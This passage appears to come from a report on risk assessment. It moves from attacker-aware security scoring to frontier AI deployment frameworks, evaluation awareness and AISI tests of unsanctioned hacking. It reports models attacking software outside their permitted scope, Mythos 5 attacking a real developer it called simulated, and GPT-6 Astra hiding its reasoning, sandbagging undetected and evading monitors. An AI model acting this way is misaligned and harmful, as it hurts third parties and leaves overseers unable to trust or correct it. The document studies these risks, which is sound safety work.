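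Brown and Cox object to defining vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs." That probability depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait for good odds, which the formula leaves out. The same site is therefore less vulnerable to an attacker who accepts worse odds than to one who waits until success is nearly certain.

The formula can also mislead a company that uses it to decide what to protect. Suppose the company expects one attack in the coming year, on one of three sites.

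| Site | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery | 0.7 | 0.5 | £20 million | £7.0 million |
| Warehouse | 0.2 | 0.5 | £10 million | £1.0 million |
| Mixing plant | 0.1 | 0.8 | £10 million | £0.8 million |

The company could spend its whole security budget on the refinery and cut the vulnerability there to 0.1, or split the budget and cut the refinery's vulnerability to 0.3 and the mixing plant's to 0.5. The next table compares the formula's totals with the loss from an attacker who studies the defences and chooses the site with the greatest expected damage.

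| Use of the budget | Total by the formula | Site the attacker chooses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet spent | £8.8 million | Refinery | £10 million |
| All on the refinery | £3.2 million | Mixing plant | £8 million |
| Split | £5.7 million | Refinery | £6 million |

Protecting only the refinery is clearly the better plan under the formula, but the attacker would then target the mixing plant, and the company would lose £2 million more than if it had split the budget. The mixing plant becomes the target because its score, the lowest, led the company to leave it unprotected.

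In an even simpler case described by Brown and Cox, a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, which the defender may be ready for, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work. The attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the defender's judgement and tries whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will prove correct.

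### Attackers who know more than the defender

Keeping the scores secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would cut deaths from that attack to 100,000. Or it can protect partly against both, which would cut deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker simply chooses B, protecting heavily against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), and splitting the protection saves 480,000.

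Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker tries A. Protecting against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting now saves 576,000:

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct but led to the worse plan because they left out what the attacker could learn. If the attacker's research could change those estimates only slightly, protecting only against B would still be best.

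Better information for the attacker can also make an attack less likely. An attacker who could check both plans would find 28% of the time that neither would work, and might give up. A defender may therefore gain by revealing some defences. Revealing a new switch would achieve nothing in the agitator example, because a machine can't respond to the information.

### Scoring the attacker's options instead

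Ezell and colleagues defended expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In response to criticism, Ezell said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that analysts can't consider information they don't have. They also quote an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises. Simple models that relied on past values came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy but missed every new outbreak of conflict. A threat score based on a quiet history can miss a new attack in the same way.

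The invented examples show that the formula *can* choose badly, but not how often it does. Brown and Cox add that nobody has shown that it produces better results than chance.

Cox instead proposes a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. This method produces the last column of the budget table, which favours the split. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) similarly lets the likelihood of each attack shift as defences change. RMS, which models catastrophes for insurers, says its game-theory estimates have proved "highly consistent" with real attacks and plots, though it is assessing its own product.

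To use these models, the defender must know what the attacker wants. Someone seeking publicity, for example, might attack the warehouse because it is next to a television studio. When the defender is unsure, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means listing the attack probabilities that fit the known facts and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list. This rule is cautious and can be expensive if the list includes attacks that nobody would attempt.

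Two other methods avoid estimating the probability of an attack. An assessor can score attackers by capability, asking whether the defence would stop someone with a given amount of time, skill, equipment and access. Or the assessor can calculate how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to pay for itself. A measure that costs £500,000 a year breaks even if it prevents one £10 million attack every 20 years, and managers can then judge whether that is plausible. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* applies this test to the extra US security spending since 2001 and concludes that the spending would have to avert 1,667 otherwise successful attacks of the assumed size each year.

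### Misuse of an AI model

OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model could cause severe harm through hacking, either because malicious people use it or because the model itself takes unauthorised action.

For malicious use, the likelihood score depends on who can use the model, what safeguards they face and what other tools they could use. Harm that attackers could cause just as easily with existing tools is not a reason to withhold a new one. The risk that the model adds beyond what existing tools already pose is its *marginal risk*.

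A developer can control access most easily when a model is *closed*, meaning that it stays on the developer's own computers. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it privately. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this short or keeps narrowing, restricting access to a new model would delay attackers by only months. A low likelihood score that depends on restricted access should therefore have an expiry date.

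Safeguards vary between companies. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way, though the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. This is a substantial improvement, but attackers can choose the company with the weakest safeguards, just as the attacker in the budget example chose the mixing plant, so stronger protection on one model may only move the misuse to another.

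The share of requests that a safeguard blocks is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Raising the filter's rate to 99.5% would still leave a 39% chance, so suspending the account after a few attempts would help much more.

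Threat scores can also go out of date quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December 2026 AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168 between the two Astra models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

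These results measure capability, which is only part of the likelihood of an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how the test differed from a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

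### When the system responds to the test

An AI system might also cause harm without any malicious user. Its failure rate in testing is evidence about deployment only if it behaves the same way in both. It may behave differently if it has *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognizes it is in a test.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it misbehaves at the rate *b*, which is also its rate in real use. Testers will then measure

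measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *b*

If the model recognises 90% of tests and the measured rate is 1%, the rate in real use is 10%. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero, however high the rate in real use is. More tests of the same kind don't help, and the 3 ÷ *n* limit no longer applies.

Awareness can also raise the measured rate, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people. AISI distinguishes this *simulation awareness* from a model recognising that its own conduct is being tested, which is more likely to make it behave well.

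### What AISI's 29% does and doesn't show

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that AISI ran before the model's release. AISI gave models difficult hacking exercises with a list of permitted targets, and counted how often a model, without being asked, attacked outsiders' software to reach its target (a *supply-chain attack*). Everything took place in simulation. This happened in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

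AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times. Even if the five repeats of each scenario were counted as a single run, the gap between Astra and Sol would be too large to be explained by chance. This is good evidence that Astra did this more often than Sol *in these scenarios*.

The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios that AISI designed to bring out this behaviour, so it doesn't tell us how often Astra would attack someone in real tasks. In the scenarios, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident, although Souly and colleagues do not think the instructions encouraged an attack. The real rate depends partly on how many real tasks resemble these scenarios, which the test can't show. If one in 100,000 did and the model behaved the same way, it would attack in about three in a million tasks. If one in 1,000 did, the rate would be about three in 10,000.

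AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the figure describes what the model tends to do without them. Customers would use the model with them on. However, some runs ended before the model had finished trying, so a longer test might have given a higher rate.

The wording of the task also affects how often the model attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks, Astra carried one out in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49. Under the example limits in MIL-STD-882C, that drop moves the behaviour from "frequent" to "probable", but 8% is still a high rate for breaking an explicit rule.

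OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different situations. A single likelihood score for "the model misbehaves" would hide the difference between those situations. OpenAI itself cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

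### Two zeros that mean different things

AISI later ran the same kind of test on eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also examined the reasoning the models wrote out while working. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic models.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
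| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 may partly reflect a lack of ability, so a more capable model with the same tendencies could attack. The zero for Opus 5.5 looks more reassuring, but Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

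Astra's attack rate may instead be higher than it would be against real targets, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. But AISI had already seen agents make unauthorised attacks on real people and organisations in July 2026, during an exercise it describes as 122 runs of seven models. Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer while stating that the person was simulated. A model can therefore mistake a real target for a simulated one, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

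Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for testing it. In reconstructions of the July incident, six of seven models often continued an attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The gap depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the target was real.

An assessor who can't estimate how often a model would attempt an attack can still score what the model could reach if it did, as with a capable human attacker. The score then depends on barriers such as monitoring and *sandboxing*, which confines a model to a closed computing environment. Souly and colleagues call such barriers increasingly critical. AISI warns that they could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, so each new model would need a new score even if the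 barriers had not changed.

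## How AI developers decide whether a model may be deployed

Most large AI developers decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do, rather than by estimating the chance that it will contribute to a disaster and comparing that chance with a limit. They set *capability thresholds*, which are limits defined by what a model can do, such as help a beginner make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs certain safeguards before release, but the developer doesn't have to state how likely it is that anyone will be hurt.

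In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) counted three companies with published policies of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They contrast capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, as HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year does for workers.

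### From a test result to a required safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each of three capabilities.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
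| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one rated Critical could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do damage before any customer uses it.

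OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some dangers have no threshold because they can't be measured. For example, OpenAI lists a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards as a subject for research. If OpenAI finds this ability in a High or Critical model, it still affects which safeguards that model needs.

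OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and chooses in advance, for each one, a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

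An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The committee considers the scores but isn't bound by them.

### The same steps as for the mixing tank

The plant manager and OpenAI go through similar steps, but they part ways at likelihood.

| Step | Mixing tank | AI model at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the job | One clean, from opening the hatch to closing it | One deployment, such as a public release or a powerful internal agent |
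| List the hazards | Blades and solvent vapour | Routes to severe harm in three areas |
| Rate severity | Choose a category, from negligible to catastrophic | Consider only severe harm |
| Rate likelihood | Choose a category, from improbable to frequent | Test what the model can do |
| Find the level | Look up the two ratings in a matrix | Below High, High or Critical |
| Act | Fit controls and score the job again | Add safeguards and assess how well they work |
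| Accept what remains | An official whose rank depends on the risk level | The chief executive or a delegate |

OpenAI considers likelihood again at the sixth step, where it commits to evaluating how likely severe harm is once the safeguards are in place. Staff choose a measure for each safeguard and a score it must reach. But the final test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework attaches no probability to that phrase.

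The military's software criticality index also sets the required work without estimating a failure rate. It goes further by requiring a programme that skips the work to record a specific level of risk.

Testing capabilities is practical because a developer can check now whether a model can break into a browser, whereas there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. But capability is only one part of risk. A model that can design a pathogen is far less dangerous if only 100 vetted scientists can use it than if 100 million anonymous users can, even though its test scores are the same. Koessler and colleagues add that risk depends on how many people want to do harm, how able they are and how well society is prepared. OpenAI tries to account for access when it chooses safeguards, and it reassesses a model if it plans a significant change, such as letting anyone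 download it.

Even the first step is harder for an AI model. The tank job has a beginning and an end, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other software it works with. They report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and an organisation won't test for a misuse it hasn't listed.

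Anthropic's policy started from the same idea. Koessler and colleagues describe the 2023 version, since revised, as matching specific capabilities to specific safety measures. Anthropic looked for improvements that would raise risk "past an unacceptable threshold", and planned to take likelihood into account later. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before launching it externally. According to a passage quoted on the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, the company must show in this review that risks have fallen to "manageable levels", a standard that leaves as much to judgement as "sufficiently minimize".

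### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The US military's top severity category, by comparison, starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

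OpenAI's definition of severe harm affects which risks its framework covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked capabilities in 2025 because the risks did not fit the definition, and now handles political manipulation through its usage policies. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would also fall short of the definition. A release decision that considered only severe harm could therefore leave out events that other industries would call disasters.

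OpenAI sets a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show compliance with the law. There, systemic risk covers "foreseeable and material" risks from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, so the attack that killed 500 people would qualify. OpenAI (2026) also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, but describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

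### Who accepts the remaining risk

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses that risk and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject its advice or decide without it.

OpenAI's board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. That is a stronger check than most plant managers face. But the committee is part of the organisation that earns money from the release, and nobody represents the people who might be harmed, whereas under the military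 standard a Serious risk needs the agreement of someone who represents those exposed.

Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to unreleased models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's, along with its training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The evaluators can publish findings that embarrass the company, which gives it a reason to listen to them, but the arrangement as reported doesn't give them a vote on whether a model is released. The same week, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

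### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical, then released

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The trigger is cautious, because doubt alone was enough to bring in stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

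On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether these examples were enough, and it took the more cautious view by rating the model Critical.

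Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, does not specify what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. For a Critical model, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Version 2 appears to be the latest it has published.

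OpenAI paused only some of its training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back larger training runs. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August. If the stricter controls were the missing standard, as one could argue, then OpenAI wrote that standard while the model that had to meet it was waiting for release. Setting limits in advance is supposed to prevent this.

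The published criterion for releasing Astra was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI required the safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without authorisation. The announcement gives test results for both requirements but no required score.

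| Evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when testers tried to trick the model into forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task | 56% of tests | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra did better than Sol on all three measures, but Sol is a less capable model. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol and each failure did three times as much damage, its expected harm would be 50% higher than Sol's. Astra also complied with about one in 12 of the trick requests, so OpenAI relies on other safeguards too, such as classifiers that block hacking and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

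One of those layers had become weaker. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that it found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, a capability threshold depends on the model performing as well as it can in the test. The framework handles this by assuming a cautious upper bound on what such a model can do, but that bound becomes harder to choose as the model gets better at hiding.

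OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, planning to give more defenders access later. This allowed OpenAI to keep the functions while reducing the number of people who could misuse them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt other users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

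### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved after alignment tests

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI stopped the release because of the model's conduct rather than a new level of ability.

The Preparedness Framework can take such a finding into account. Under it, a developer can argue that a capable model is safe because it consistently follows instructions that rule out severe harm, and attempts to escape a container or lie to a user count as evidence against that argument. But it doesn't define "consistently" with a number. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, although it too had gone beyond its authorised scope in AISI's tests. Without a common threshold, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI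 held the two models to the same standard.

The decision is still evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a test. OpenAI had already started to tighten its safeguards earlier in a model's development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

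### Ratings such as "low" and "very low"

Some developers rate the remaining risk in words. Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and misalignment risk "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. These ratings suggest that the risk rose, but readers can't tell from them whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold.

Budescu's experiments with climate reports showed how widely people can misread words for likelihood. "Low risk" is even vaguer because it combines likelihood with severity, so it could describe a small chance of a catastrophe or a larger chance of a minor failure.

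A verbal rating can be useful if it is defined and tied to an action. Koessler and colleagues accept that a rule such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low" is a qualitative risk threshold, and note that regulators seem to use such rules very rarely. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had no effect on what anyone did, which fits Manuele's point that every level should have an action attached.

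### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because its marginal risk, the amount it adds to an existing danger, is small. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks. They say the increase should be given as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

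Choosing what to compare the model with is harder. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000, and five companies each release a model that raises it by a tenth. If each company compares its model with the world just before its own release, each reports a 10% increase, even though together they have raised the chance by 61%.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability against a fixed baseline, so the standard doesn't shift as new models are released. It compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But when OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient, it also considers what other companies have already released. When a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own if it finds that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk,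 announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

The third condition stops OpenAI from becoming less careful than all its competitors, but it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to whichever company is least careful. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger in counting models that competitors are *expected* to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

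### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect capability tests to harm. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the steps that lead from a capability to the harm, and sets the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that limit.

The following figures are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. It assumes that 100 people a year will seek the model's help with such an attack, and that its safeguards fail to stop one in 100 of them. When the chances are small, the added risk is roughly

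added risk = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × added chance that each succeeds

On these assumptions, one person a year gets past the safeguards. The model must therefore raise that person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000, and the company would design its biology tests to detect that level of help. If a later model raised the chance to 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to stop all but one person in 10,000.

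To do the calculation, the company has to state its assumptions, and someone can then object that 1,000 people might try. The calculation also makes thresholds comparable. Without it, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from hacking as from biology, because the two tests don't share a scale. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after finishing an expensive model, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

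One objection to estimating a model's risk is that nobody knows the inputs. There are few past incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues note that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold intelligence on people who might misuse them. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

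Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would still rely mainly on capability thresholds, and crossing a risk threshold might require them to notify the board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This compromise is reasonable, but it weakens the protection against wishful thinking, because a company could dismiss an inconvenient estimate as unreliable.

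Choosing the limit would be difficult even with perfect risk estimates. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits in other industries that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. A limit that covers only harm within 12 months would suit a company's annual planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, because companies currently make these choices for everyone without stating them.

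### The missing number, and the developers' reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, complains that no developer's framework states how much residual risk is acceptable. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair in OpenAI's case, because two executives could read the same test results, disagree about whether to release a model, and both be following the framework.

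Developers' best argument against setting a numerical risk threshold is that the number would imply more precision than they have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

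This is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a weaker reason not to state a limit. A company can say that it would refuse a one in 1,000 chance of killing thousands of people, even if it can't yet prove that a model meets that limit. The public would then at least know what the company means by "sufficiently". The company would also face the awkward question of how it knows that a model meets the limit, which may be part of why developers prefer words to numbers.

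OpenAI has instead moved towards shared capability limits. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. They suggest measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Common thresholds would reduce the business a careful company loses to a careless one. But perplexity is a less direct measure of potential harm than whether a model can build a working cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues consider the amount of computing used in training, another indirect measure, suitable only as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny, and the same caution would apply to perplexity.

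### What the law requires

The law has so far defined the harm more precisely than the acceptable chance of it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers incidents in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. These figures set the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability, so two developers could both publish a framework even if one's risk were one in a million and the other's one in 100.

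The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by whether their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must manage the models' risks with measures that are proportionate and account for severity and probability. For "high-risk" systems, a separate category based on how people use the AI, the provider must judge that the residual risk is acceptable.

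Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set explicit criteria for accepting risk. They define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk, much as a plant manager does under ANSI Z10.

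## Attempts to estimate the probability of harm from AI

A company that sets a limit on the chance of a disaster also needs a way to estimate that chance for each AI model. Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* for accidents that happen too rarely to estimate their probability from past cases. They break an accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates. Several research groups have recently tried this for AI.

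### How the method works

The assessor first defines the outcome and the period in which it could occur. The period matters for AI, as it did for the tank, because the chance of harm accumulates across users and over time, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes.

The assessor then traces the paths to that outcome, usually with one of two diagrams. An *event tree* starts with a first event, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works back to its causes. For the mixing tank, it would start with the technician's death under the blades, which requires a moving agitator and a person inside at the same time. A timer, the control-room button or a lock on the wrong motor would each be enough to explain the agitator's movement.

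Next, the assessor estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of the separate paths gives the probability of the outcome. Finally, the assessor uses the uncertainty in each step to work out how uncertain the total is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex system.

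There is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check an estimate of their probability. A *frequentist*, who bases probabilities on how often events occur, might put the chance of an event that has never happened at zero. A *Bayesian* starts with a judgement about the probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Most estimates of AI risk are Bayesian, so a figure such as "1 in 10,000" partly reflects the assessors' judgement. Two teams could report the same figure, one after years of study and the other after a quick guess. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) therefore discusses reporting the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate, which helps a manager decide whether to act on the estimate or gather more data.

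### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. An AI company wants to know the chance that, within a year, someone will use its model to take over a chemical plant's controls and release a gas that kills people nearby. The company has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Step | Best guess | Attempts a year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | 10 people a year | 10 |
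| They get past the model's safeguards | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| They break into the plant's office network | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |
| They reach the plant's controls | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 |
| The plant's separate safety system fails to stop the release | 1 in 100 | 0.000005 |

The result is about 1 in 200,000 a year, one-twentieth of the limit.

If all five figures were three times too low, the true chance would be about 1 in 820, well over the limit, and if all were three times too high, it would be about 1 in 49 million. Neither extreme is likely if the errors are unrelated, because some would cancel out.

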